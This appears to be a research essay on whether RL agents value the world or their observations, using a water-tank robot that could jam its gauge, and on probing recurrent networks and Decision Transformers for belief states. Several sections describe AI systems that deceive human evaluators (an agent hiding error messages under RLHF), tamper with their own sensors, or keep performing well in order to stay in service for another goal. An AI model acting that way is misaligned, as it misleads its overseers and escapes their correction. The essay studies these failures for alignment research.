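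This ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same, since rewards with the same Q-function have the same optimal policies. It can matter when the environment changes, for example if a lever that was disconnected in training is later connected. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose effects have changed and any expected reward we choose, some reward function fits the training values perfectly and gives the action that expected reward. Training values alone therefore don't determine what a working lever is worth to the robot, and its behaviour will depend on how the learning algorithm generalises. The theorem assumes that the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, as the reading reward does. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, $S'$-redistribution leaves it unchanged.

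Some ambiguity in the reward is harmless even after transfer. A designer can give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. The potentials of intermediate states cancel along a trajectory, so the best policies stay the same in every environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that observing an expert's behaviour can at best determine the reward up to such additions.

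Data from a changed environment can remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose a robot gets $w$ for each step with a full tank and $v$ for each "full" reading. With a working gauge, its expected reward per step is $(w + 0.8v)\,b + 0.1v$, so only the sum $w + 0.8v$ can affect its choices. The lever separates the two weights by letting the robot jam the gauge instead of refilling the tank. At $b = 0.2$, jamming beats refilling only if $v$ is more than about 5.4 times $w$, so a robot that refills might still care about the readings five times as much as about the water. Refilling at $b = 0.9$ puts a much tighter limit on $v$. Jamming then loses little water, so a robot that still refills must have $v$ below about $0.36w$.

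Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) automate the choice of such tests in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Earlier work found that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Their method first watches the expert in each available environment, then returns to the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

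The method's assumptions may not hold for an agent with unknown values. It requires an expert that acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, and a reward built from a known list of features. An experimenter who had never considered that an agent might value the gauge would leave it off the list.

Partial observability adds a problem when a person supplies the training signal. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs and the algorithm infers a reward from their choices. In the paper's model, the agent sees the whole state but the person sees only observations, so the person judges each run by its expected return given those observations. Two return functions produce the same feedback if they have the same average over what the person thinks might have happened.

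In one example, an agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the person judging it with or without the command. The person's choices therefore determine only the average value of the two cases, and the reward inferred from them could assign an arbitrarily high value to hiding errors. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

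Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity doesn't always arise, because observations that are merely noisy, such as gauge readings, can leave no ambiguity for a person who reasons correctly about them. They also compared ordinary learning from feedback with a version that models what the person can see, on four small test cases. The ordinary version found the best policy in none of them and the modified version in three, although they attribute one of those three to luck.

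### Utility over inferred states

A designer could try to avoid these problems by defining the agent's goal in terms of the water itself. *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and learns about this from its history. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent scores each possible future by the utility functions it would consider likely if that future came about, then takes the action with the best expected score. If the tank robot considered "water matters" and "readings matter" equally likely, refilling at $b = 0.2$ would score 0.905 and jamming would score 0.60.

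Such an agent might try to steer its own learning. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, describes agents that shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule on a correct model gains nothing from this on average, because it can't expect evidence to move its probabilities in a direction chosen in advance.

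Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent learn a model of its environment and compute utility from the states it infers. If $z$ is a possible history of hidden states and $q$ is the learned model, the utility of a history is

$$u(h) = \sum_z \Pr(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

For the tank this reduces to $u(h) = b$. It has the same form as the history reward $R(h,a)$, but the agent computes it itself and keeps doing so after training. When the robot considers the lever, its model predicts that a jammed gauge will read "full" whatever the tank contains. Those readings would carry no information, so the belief would stay at 0.2 and the robot would expect no gain from jamming the gauge.

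Hibbard describes a case where the agent has a reason to leave its observations alone. Three on-off variables run through a cycle of seven configurations, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also use a device called a delusion box to overwrite its observations. It chooses not to, because its model correctly predicts that it would then miss the slips and guess less accurately. If the cycle never slipped, an agent that had learned it would lose nothing by overwriting its observations.

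This protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. If the robot's model doesn't allow for a jammed gauge, three "full" readings after it pulls the lever will raise its belief that the tank is full from 0.2 to more than 0.99, and it will be satisfied with a tank that is probably empty. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts that, although utility would ideally depend on the true state, an agent has only its model, and errors in the model become errors in its utility. The designer also has to describe the valued thing before the agent has learned a model, and hope that the description matches something in it. In the example with three variables, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because exactly one variable fits. Hibbard supports his case with examples, not with a proof for a broad class of agents.

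Defining utility over states does not ensure that an agent values more than its observations, because the gauge it observes is part of the world. Whether the gauge reads full is a fact about the state, and a utility function can depend on that fact alone. Everitt and Hutter split the state into an inner part and a self-delusion that alters what the agent perceives. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner part has no incentive to delude itself. But a reward signal that the delusion can alter is also a function of the whole state, and an agent that maximises it will choose the delusion.

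A function over histories can also value the world rather than observations. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Armstrong proves that, for an agent with a fixed number of steps, any utility over worlds has a matching reward over histories that leads to the same choices, and vice versa. For the tank, the reward at each step can be $\Pr(\text{full} \mid h)$. This reward takes only the history as input, but pulling the lever doesn't raise it, because the history includes the pull. The equivalence requires exact probabilities, and it can fail when there is no last step. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent never presses a button and 0 if it ever does. Armstrong builds each reward from the utility expected if the agent follows some fixed policy from then on. If that policy eventually presses the button, the expected utility is always 0, so every reward is 0 and gives the agent no reason to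 avoid pressing it.

The two kinds of value therefore differ in how the function responds when the readings don't match the actual state of the water. We can't tell which kind a function expresses from the type of its input.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement Learning with Imperceptible Rewards* (2019) instead considers an agent that never receives the reward but could estimate it at any moment through some experiment, though the experiment may take time or resources. For example, the tank robot might open the lid and look. The reward depends on what the experiment would find, so the robot gains nothing by jamming the gauge as long as the lid still opens. But if the gauge were the only access to the tank and the jam were permanent, no experiment could distinguish a full tank from an empty one, and the reward would have to be the same for both.

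### What do the inferred states refer to?

Suppose that an agent does compute its utility from a variable in its model, and that the variable usually rises when the water does. This still leaves open what the variable stands for. Wentworth calls this *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they infer, such as a stranger's happiness, and they want the stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. But they can only describe such things in terms of their own model of the world, which may be wrong. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, and not just about their own estimate of it, even though ghosts may not exist.

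The robot could have a milder version of this problem. Its model might contain a single variable for "full" while the real tank has two chambers, one full and one dry. The model doesn't determine whether that state satisfies the robot's goal. Or the variable might track the pressure in the outlet pipe, which rose and fell with the water throughout training. A researcher who found the variable would probably label it "water". So anyone who claims that an agent values the latent state has to specify which feature of that state it values, and a good match in training isn't enough to identify the feature.

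Wentworth also argues that behaviour leaves utility badly underdetermined, even for a perfectly rational agent. Choices depend only on the agent's estimates, and only on things its actions can affect. Nothing the robot does would show whether it values the water in a second tank that its pump can't reach.

This matters for building AI that serves human values. An AI that adopts a person's model of the world also adopts its mistakes, but a better model may contain nothing that matches what the person cares about. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. People rank a world lower when they see mass graves in the news, so the AI learns to keep atrocities out of the news.

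### Does a trained policy value anything?

The discussion so far assumes that the robot has values and considers what they are about. A well-known objection, which *Two notions of a goal* takes up, is that reward is not the trained policy's optimization target. Policy-gradient methods use reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these computations need not represent reward or water. A robot might follow the rule "pump after a single 'full', wait after two" without evaluating anything. Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it during training, including full tanks, "full" readings and the actions that usually lead to them.

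*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a goal as the measure of success that drives learning from a goal as the target state that the agent acts to bring about. If learning stops at deployment, only the target state still guides action. The tank robot's reward is its measure of success, but showing that the trained policy has a target state would take further evidence.

The objection is weaker against some designs than others. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer gwern that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The reply is most convincing for an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the highest, since predicted reward directly determines what it does. But even with this agent, it can be unclear whether the value is about the tank. If its predictor learned from gauge readings while the lever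 was disconnected, it may have learned to predict reward from either the water or the display.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris ask which actions a pattern of cognition would lead to, and how far those actions would help the pattern survive training and influence behaviour in deployment. Several very different patterns do equally well. A tank robot might keep the tank full because it wants reward, or because it wants to stay in service to pursue some unrelated long-term goal. Or it might have what *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls a kludge, a set of proxies tailored to the training tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* presents these as the central possibilities, not a complete list. All three robots behave identically in training, so a robot with no unified goal fits the training record as well as one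 that values the water or one that values its readings.

Any policy maximises some utility function, for instance one that gives 1 to the action the policy takes after each history and 0 to every other action. So even if a value is just a compact description of behaviour, whatever happens inside the agent, saying that a robot values water is informative only if it predicts the robot's behaviour in cases the description was not based on.

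Suppose the gauge sticks at "empty" but the robot can hear the tank overflowing. A robot that values having water in the tank and understands what the sound means should stop pumping. One that values "full" readings should try to free the gauge. A robot controlled by a kludge that includes the rule "pump after 'empty'" will keep pumping.

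## Do recurrent networks trained on reward infer the latent state or only store the history?

If the tank robot's values track the water, its network must carry information about how likely the tank is to be full, and a researcher can look for that information in the memory vector. Failing to find it would be strong evidence against any claim that the robot's values depend on the tank, though finding it would not settle what the robot values.

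A recurrent network may compute a belief about the latent state as observations come in, or it may only store the observations in its memory vector, from which the belief can be calculated later. Experimenters can easily confuse the two, because the probe they use to read the belief from the memory vector is itself a trained model and may be doing the calculation.

### How recurrent Q-learning works

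For an agent that acts as well as possible from now on, the Q-function of a history satisfies

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a') \;\middle|\; h,a \right]$$

where $h'$ is the history $h$ extended by the action $a$ and the next observation. Recurrent Q-learning trains a network until its outputs come close to satisfying this equation. Each step goes as follows.

1. The network receives the last action and the new observation.
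2. It uses them to update its memory vector from $m_{t-1}$ to $m_t$.
3. A second part of the network turns $m_t$ into one Q-value for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes tries another.
4. Once the reward and the next observation arrive, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, $\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a') - Q(h,a)$.
5. The algorithm changes the network's weights a little in the direction that shrinks $\delta^2$.

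Suppose the tank robot has read "full, full", and its network gives waiting a value of 60. The robot waits, earns a reward of 1 and reads "full" again. The highest Q-value for the longer history is 62. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is $1 + 0.99 \times 62 - 60 = 2.38$, so the algorithm raises the value of waiting after "full, full".

Step 5 also has to change how the network remembers. The output depends on $m_t$, which depends on $m_{t-1}$, and so on back to the first reading. The algorithm follows this chain backwards and works out how a small change in each weight, at every time step where the network used it, would have altered the output. An error at time step 50 can therefore change what the network does with the reading at time step 1. This effect tends to fade over long gaps. Gated cells such as the GRU (gated recurrent unit) can carry a number forward almost unchanged, which is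 partly why most networks in this field use them.

The error is computed from only the reward and the network's own outputs, not from the latent state or the belief. So if the memory vector comes to resemble a belief, it does so because that helped to predict reward.

### Does the memory vector carry the belief?

Lambrechts and colleagues (2022) trained five recurrent network designs this way and measured repeatedly during training how much information their memory vectors contained about the correct belief. The researchers knew the rules of each environment, so they could calculate the belief or, where the state was continuous, approximate it with a set of sampled states.

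In the T-Maze, the agent walks down a corridor of 50 or 100 cells to a junction, where it must turn the correct way to reach a treasure with a reward of 4. Only the first observation indicates which way to turn, and the corridor cells all look alike. In a harder version, 30% of moves go in a random direction. In Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a summit while observing only a noisy reading of its altitude, and in the harder version the direction it faces is unknown.

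The measure was mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If a memory vector tells us which of eight equally common beliefs is correct, it carries three bits about the belief. Calculating this exactly is impractical for long lists of numbers, so the researchers trained a separate network $T$ to score pairs made of a memory vector and a belief. In the real pairs both came from the same history, and in the shuffled pairs they came from different ones. Whatever $T$ is,

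$$I(m; b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T}\right]$$

so training $T$ to make the right-hand side as large as possible gives an estimate from below. If the memory revealed nothing about the belief, real and shuffled pairs would look alike and the bound could not rise above zero.

Information about the belief increased during training, along with the return. The 50-cell maze has 102 states in which the agent can still act, so a memory that identified the state exactly would carry $\log_2 102 \approx 6.7$ bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Across all networks and stages of training, the correlation between information and return was 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four environments. Designs with low returns, such as the LSTM (another gated cell) in the mazes, usually carried less information. These correlations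 are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because almost anything that improves with training will correlate with return.

In the maze without random moves, acting well takes only one bit of memory, for the direction of the treasure, because the agent can see when it has reached the junction. Yet no network with less than about five bits earned the maximum return. This is probably because a network that predicts Q-values has to track the agent's position, even though the position doesn't affect the right move. Under the best policy, discounting makes the treasure worth only about 1.5 at the far end of a 50-cell corridor, compared with 4 at the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues likewise note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the history than the best policy does.

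The histories change during training, so the measured information could rise even if the GRU's memory worked no better. A better policy visits more of the corridor, so there is more to know about the agent's position. Lambrechts and colleagues checked for this by also measuring the GRU on histories from noisier policies, including a completely random one. The information rose there too, although it rose less when the policy was noisier.

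The larger problem is that mutual information can't distinguish inference from storage. The belief is a function of the history, so a memory that stored every observation and action would determine the belief completely and have the highest possible mutual information with it. In the T-Maze without random moves, the task mostly requires storage anyway, along with some counting of steps.

In a further experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the memory vectors generally came to carry more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part, and this change continued long after the policy had become optimal. One of the five designs was an exception. In the maze, it never discarded the irrelevant information, and with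 four extra variables it did not learn the relevant part either. For the other designs, the result rules out a memory that stores everything, but not one that stores only the relevant observations. A tank robot that kept its last ten gauge readings and dropped its weather readings would produce the same pattern without combining any readings into a belief.

### Networks that only predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict discounted future reward without choosing any actions. They used two tasks that other researchers had given to mice. In Task 1, a drop of liquid always follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. Task 2 is the same, except that the liquid is omitted without warning on 10% of trials.

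The networks received only the odours and the rewards. To predict well in Task 2, a network has to treat the absence of a reward as evidence that none is coming. If no reward has come two seconds after an odour, the probability that none will come has risen from 0.1 to about 0.2. After 2.8 seconds it is 1, and the next event can only be another odour.

This changes how surprising a late reward should be. In Task 1, the reward becomes more imminent as the wait grows, so a late one causes a smaller prediction error. In Task 2, a long wait suggests that no reward is coming, so a late one causes a larger error. The mice's dopamine neurons had shown both patterns, and the trained networks' prediction errors did too.

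Each task has 25 latent states when time is divided into 0.2-second steps, so the belief is a list of 25 probabilities. For each of twelve networks per task, Hennig and colleagues fitted a linear readout (a weighted sum of the numbers in the memory vector) to predict each probability, and tested it on new trials.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in beliefs explained, Task 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
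| Share of variance in beliefs explained, Task 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

After the networks were trained, a second probe predicted the true latent state much better than it had before training, and nearly as well as the correct belief, which sets the upper limit for any probe. Training did not require this, since the networks only had to output a single number at each step.

However, networks did not need a belief-like memory to learn correct values. Networks with a memory of just two numbers also learned to predict reward accurately, although the probes recovered much less of the belief from them than from larger networks. Many beliefs lead to the same prediction, so a small network can merge them and still predict accurately. Hennig and colleagues point out that merging loses an advantage of the full belief, which is enough for any task in the same environment. An animal that is sometimes thirsty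 and sometimes hungry, for example, could use one belief for both purposes. Training on a single reward does not push a network to keep information needed only for another goal.

A probe of the untrained network already explained about 40% of the variance in the beliefs, as the "before training" column shows.

### What an untrained memory can hold

Suppose the tank robot's memory is a single number, and its update rule is to halve the old number and then add 1 for a "full" reading or subtract 1 for an "empty" one. For a tank whose state stays fixed:

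| Readings | Belief that the tank is full | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| full | 0.90 | 1 |
| full, empty, full | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| full, full, empty | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| empty, full, full | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| full, full | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| full, empty | 0.50 | −0.5 |

Every possible history produces a different number, so with unlimited precision this memory preserves the full history. But it does not infer the latent state, because its rule would be the same if the gauge were right 60% of the time or if there were no tank.

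A weighted sum can still extract the belief from memories of this kind. If the first number, $m_1$, shrinks to a half before each new reading and a second number, $m_2$, shrinks to a quarter, then $3m_1 - 2m_2$ equals the number of "full" readings minus the number of "empty" ones for any history of up to two readings. (After "full, empty", for example, $3 \times (-0.5) - 2 \times (-0.75) = 0$.) With $n$ numbers that fade at different rates, some weighted sum gives this difference for every history of up to $n$ readings. The log odds that the tank is full are this difference times the logarithm of nine.

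A linear probe trained on correct beliefs would find the weights 3 and −2 and recover the belief perfectly, even though the memory kept only a faded record. The probe would learn from its training labels how to weigh the evidence, so its success would not show that the memory tracks the tank. Real networks have limited precision, and the weights grow quickly with the length of the history, so a probe recovers the belief less well for long histories. But it can still recover a lot from a memory vector with hundreds of random elements.

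This idea is the basis of reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only the part that reads from it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, came across the effect while studying networks trained on families of tasks, such as predicting the flips of a coin whose bias changes between episodes. The optimal predictor for that task only needs to count the heads and tails so far. The trained networks behaved almost identically to such optimal predictors. The researchers then trained another network to translate the memory states of one agent into those of the other. On many tasks, the memory states of untrained networks matched those of the optimal agent about as closely as the states of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that each history takes a large random network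 through its own path of memory states, so the network stores its inputs perfectly.

Hennig and colleagues deliberately ran the same kind of control. They scaled the random connections so that activity died away slowly, froze them, and trained only the weighted sum that outputs the value. With suitable scaling, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones and reproduced the dopamine pattern. Probes could also recover both the beliefs and the true states from them. The increase from 0.41 to 0.67 in the earlier table therefore partly reflects how the baseline networks were initialized, and a fair baseline is the best random network rather than the default one.

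### How far a frozen memory gets

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested how well agents perform with such a memory. They froze the recurrent weights of two standard cells, the GRU and the LRU (linear recurrent unit), at their random starting values and trained the rest of the agent as usual. The table compares these agents with fully trained ones.

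| Test | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay over which the agent always recalled one bit (steps) | 128 | 128 | 512 | 256 |
| Average return, 18 settings of memory games and control tasks | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Average return, simulated robots with positions or velocities hidden | 843 | 773 | 832 | 792 |
| Average return, four games played from images | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

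On average, the frozen memories scored only slightly lower than the trained ones, and in the image games the frozen LRU scored higher. The gap was larger on some tasks. On the hardest version of a pole-balancing task with part of the state hidden, the trained GRU scored 1.00 and the frozen one 0.70. On a medium-difficulty task where the agent must repeat its first observation, the trained GRU scored 0.66 and the frozen one 0.40, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

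The averages also include settings that are uninformative about memory, because in about a third of the 18, the trained recurrent networks did little or no better than a network without any memory. In the frozen networks, Wang and colleagues kept trainable layers before and between the recurrent cells, so training could still shape what went into the second cell. When they also froze the layers that follow each recurrent cell, the average return on the 18 settings fell from 0.46 to 0.39 for the LRU and from 0.39 to 0.34 for the GRU.

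Many of these tasks mainly reward an agent for remembering something and using it later, which a random memory does well. Tasks that require a running total should be harder, because a random memory gives old events less weight than recent ones and counting requires weighing them all equally. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj in which agents with frozen networks failed on three such tasks: accumulating evidence from towers along a route, and two forms of counting.

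Trained agents seem to combine evidence over time. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), recurrent agents judged whether a noisy field of dots was moving left or right, and were correct on 93.3% of trials. A hand-built detector that added up its evidence without loss reached 80.3% with one step of accumulation and 89.1% with three. The agents either used more than three steps or extracted more from each step than the detector did. This comparison doesn't show which part of the agent adds up the evidence, since a trained readout could do so from a stored history.

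The distinction between inferring the latent state and storing the history matters for what a probe can establish about a frozen agent with a trained readout. The agent as a whole turns readings into something like a belief, but not in its memory. A probe attached to the memory gives the same result whether the agent's own readout computes the belief, computes a rougher summary, or ignores most of what the memory holds.

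### Signs that the memory itself does the work

Passing a test is no evidence that a recurrent network infers the latent state if a network with random recurrent weights can pass it too. Hennig and colleagues found a test that random networks failed. It examines how the network's activity changes over time rather than what a probe can decode from it.

When no odour or reward arrives for a while, the correct belief settles into "waiting for the next odour" and stays there. It should return to this resting point 14 steps after an odour in Task 2, because no reward can arrive later than that, and about 10 steps after a reward, which is the shortest gap before the next odour. Most trained networks also had a single resting point, and every trained network took longer to return to rest after an odour than after a reward. Every Task 1 network also took longer to settle after an odour than any Task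 2 network, as expected of a network that has never learned that a reward can fail to come. The best random networks took around 200 steps to settle after either event, with no difference on average between the two.

In a third task, blocks of five trials had either small or large rewards, and only the rewards indicated the block type. Between trials, a trained network's memory settled into one of two states, depending on the block type. After long enough without input, it drifted back to a single resting state, but the two states remained distinct for as long as the longest gap between trials in training.

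The settling times are a coarse test, because a network that had learned two timers, one for odours and one for rewards, would pass without representing any probabilities. Even the networks with a two-number memory passed, although probes recovered little of the belief from them. The test does show that training shaped the memory to fit the task, which a good linear readout alone would not show.

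A more demanding test would compare the memory vector after the two sequences discussed earlier, "full, empty, full" and "full, full, empty". A memory that keeps only the belief would be the same after both, while one that stores the readings would differ. Results from Mikulik and colleagues suggest that trained networks fall somewhere in between. The network's states could be translated well into those of the optimal agent, but the reverse translation did not always work. They argue that the likely reason is that the network keeps distinctions the optimal agent drops, for example between heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. One state of the optimal agent then corresponds to two states of the network, and no translation can produce both. Training does not penalise a network for remembering too much, so a network that fails this test may still hold the belief along with the extra information.

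### Tasks where storage is not enough

Another way to keep the probe from computing the latent state itself is to choose a state that a simple probe can't calculate from a record of the inputs. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses small machines with a hidden state that updates with every symbol. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The agent picks about half of the symbols, the environment picks the rest at random, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the final number of 1s is even.

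The agent sees every symbol, so the history fully determines the state, and the network only has to compute it. A weighted sum of the individual symbols can't give the parity, because changing any one symbol flips the parity, and whether it goes up or down depends on all the others. If a linear probe finds the parity in the memory vector, the network has almost certainly computed it rather than only storing the symbols.

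Allchin first checked that a GRU could represent the state. Trained with the correct states as labels, it identified them with 100% accuracy, even on sequences four times longer than those in training. When trained on reward with a basic actor-critic algorithm, the agent achieved 66% of the best possible success rate on parity, about the same as random play, and the probe did no better than guessing. Five times as much training did not change either result. A stronger algorithm, PPO, raised the success rate to about 80% of the best possible, and the probe did 13 to 20 percentage points better than guessing, compared with about 46 points for a perfect memory.

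Chance may explain why parity is so hard to learn from reward. One random symbol late in the sequence makes an odd and an even total equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Unless the agent's later choices respond to the count, the reward then carries no information about its earlier choices, so training gets no signal about which ones to reinforce. Allchin proves a bound on this signal for agents whose later actions ignore earlier symbols. If the agent controls half of the steps, the bound halves with each further step, so after ten steps it is down to about a thousandth. The proof fits the results, though it doesn't describe how real training unfolds.

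A machine is especially hard to learn if no symbol leads from two different states to the same state, because the network then has to remember the effect of everything that has happened. The tank avoids this difficulty if the pump always works, because a refill leads to "full" from either state and whatever came before no longer matters. Allchin generated 153 machines at random, trained five networks on each with PPO, and counted a failure when the probe achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing.

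| Type of machine | Number | Probe fails to recover the state |
|---|---|---|
| No symbol merges states | 103 | 86 |
| Some symbol may merge states | 50 | 20 |

A more flexible probe gave nearly the same classification, so the network probably did not encode the state in a form that the linear probe could not detect.

The agent also usually earned poor rewards on the 106 machines where the probe failed. It achieved less than 48% of the best possible success rate on half of them and reached 85% on only two. High reward without the state does occur, but it was rare here. So when a task requires the latent state, a successful agent usually has it in its memory. This supports the view that training on reward can teach inference, but the training often fails on tasks that the same network can learn perfectly from labels.

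Allchin's results also make it less clear that frozen weights alone caused the networks' failures on counting tasks. The agents in those tasks learned with a basic actor-critic algorithm, and that kind of algorithm made no progress on parity even with a trainable memory.

Better observations help more than extra training. With PPO alone on a five-state counter, the probe beat guessing by only 14 points. Allchin then gave the agent an extra signal that identified the true state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. The probe then beat guessing by 38 points, or by 47 when the network also had to predict the signal. The success rate reached at least 90% of the best possible in both cases.

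### Does the agent use what the probe finds?

An agent can have the state in its memory and still perform poorly. In one of Allchin's tasks, the agent earns its reward if the sequence ends in 1000. The probe recovered the state 62 points above guessing, yet the agent achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate.

How a network represents the belief also matters. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) gave agents an approximate belief, so the agents did not have to infer one, and varied only the method of compressing it into a list of numbers. Across eight tasks, the compressions that allowed the most accurate reconstruction of the belief did not necessarily lead to good decisions. Pretraining the compression to predict something relevant to the task often helped a lot, but it could hurt when it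 discarded the uncertainty the agent needed to decide whether to gather information.

Making uncertainty explicit may not help much either. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) compared an agent that kept a running estimate and its uncertainty to one that kept an ordinary recurrent summary. On a small guessing task, the first earned an average return of 0.919 and the second earned 0.924. But an agent with no memory earned 0.909, so the task was a weak test of either kind of memory.

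To test whether an agent uses the state that a probe decodes, Allchin edited the agent's memory vector so that the probe would decode a different state, then checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited the new state. His control was an edit of the same size in a random direction. In seven agents that had received extra training to predict the true state, the edit produced the expected action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. Agents trained on reward alone gave mixed results. On a task where the sequence has to end in 101, the rate ranged from 4% to 47% across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. In two of the five runs, the edit had no more effect than a random one, although the probe could decode the state.

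This is the most direct evidence available for networks of this kind, but it comes from a few small tasks. Researchers have done more such editing on transformers. Such edits also can't distinguish a robot that values water from one that values "full" readings, because either would stop pumping if we raised its stored belief that the tank is full.

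## What does a Decision Transformer learn in place of a value function?

A network trained by Q-learning has to output values, so training pushes its memory to track whatever those values depend on. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed an agent that never outputs a value. They trained a transformer on logs of past behaviour, much as language models are trained on text, and let the user choose how much reward the agent should aim for.

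Training a Decision Transformer is a form of offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try out actions itself. The agents that produced those episodes may have been skilled, mediocre or random.

### Asking for a return

The log shows how each episode ended, so every step in it can carry a label with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. There is no discounting:

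$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T$$

An episode then becomes a sequence with three items, or tokens, per step:

$$(R_0, o_0, a_0, R_1, o_1, a_1, R_2, o_2, a_2, \ldots)$$

The transformer reads the last $K$ steps of this sequence (30 or 50 in Chen and colleagues' Atari experiments). At each observation, it predicts the action that the logged agent took next, using only that observation and the tokens before it. Training raises the probability it assigns to the logged action, without computing a temporal-difference error or searching for a better action.

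The return isn't known yet when the model acts, so the user supplies a target. Suppose the user runs the tank robot for 100 steps and asks for a return of 90. If the tank is full on the first step, the robot gets a reward of 1 and the return-to-go drops to 89, but if the tank is empty, it stays at 90. At every step, the model outputs the action a logged agent would probably have taken on the way to collecting the current return-to-go.

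Chen and colleagues report that this simple method averaged 74.7 on nine sets of logs from simulated walking and hopping robots, where an expert scores 100. CQL, a strong value-based method for logged data, averaged 63.9. Decision Transformer roughly matched or beat CQL on three Atari games and did far worse on a fourth.

### Where the value information enters

With unlimited data and a large enough network, the model would reproduce the frequencies in the log. By Bayes' rule, these are

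$$P(a \mid h, R) = P(a \mid h)\, \frac{P(R \mid h, a)}{P(R \mid h)}$$

where $R$ is the requested return-to-go. The factor $P(a \mid h)$ is how often the logged agents took action $a$ after history $h$, and the fraction raises or lowers that frequency according to how often the action led to $R$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, point out that $P(R \mid h,a)$ is the full distribution of returns of which the Q-function is the average. It describes what happened when the logged agents carried on as they usually did, so the average is the value of their policy and not of the best one.

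The link to value is closest when the return can only be 1 for success or 0 for failure. *Learning from Failures* (2026) proves that asking for success then gives

$$P(a \mid h, \text{success}) = P(a \mid h)\, \frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}$$

The proof in *Learning from Failures* (2026) is for visible states, but histories can take their place. In the task with two doors and a sign, suppose the logged agents read the sign in half of the episodes and always won, and guessed in the other half and won half the time. The overall success rate is then $V = 0.75$, and a model asked for success reads the sign with probability $0.5 \times 1 / 0.75$, or two thirds. Q-learning would settle on reading it every time. If two equally common actions succeed 60% and 50% of the time, a model asked for success picks the better one with a probability of only 0.55. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes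 the method as a conservative way to improve on the logged policy, but one that becomes too conservative when actions have little influence on success.

The model never has to output $P(R \mid h,a)$, and its outputs don't determine it. Comparing two actions removes $P(R \mid h)$:

$$\frac{P(a \mid h,R)}{P(a' \mid h,R)} = \frac{P(a \mid h)}{P(a' \mid h)} \times \frac{P(R \mid h,a)}{P(R \mid h,a')}$$

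So the action probabilities depend on how much more likely one action is than another to lead to $R$, but not on how likely $R$ is overall. Suppose the tank robot's pump is broken, neither action carries a penalty, and the logged robots saw only the gauge. The last fraction is then 1 for every $R$. The model can output the same probabilities after ten "full" readings as after ten "empty" ones, although a value function would assign the two histories very different values. A Decision Transformer need not represent expected return, except where it affects which action comes next.

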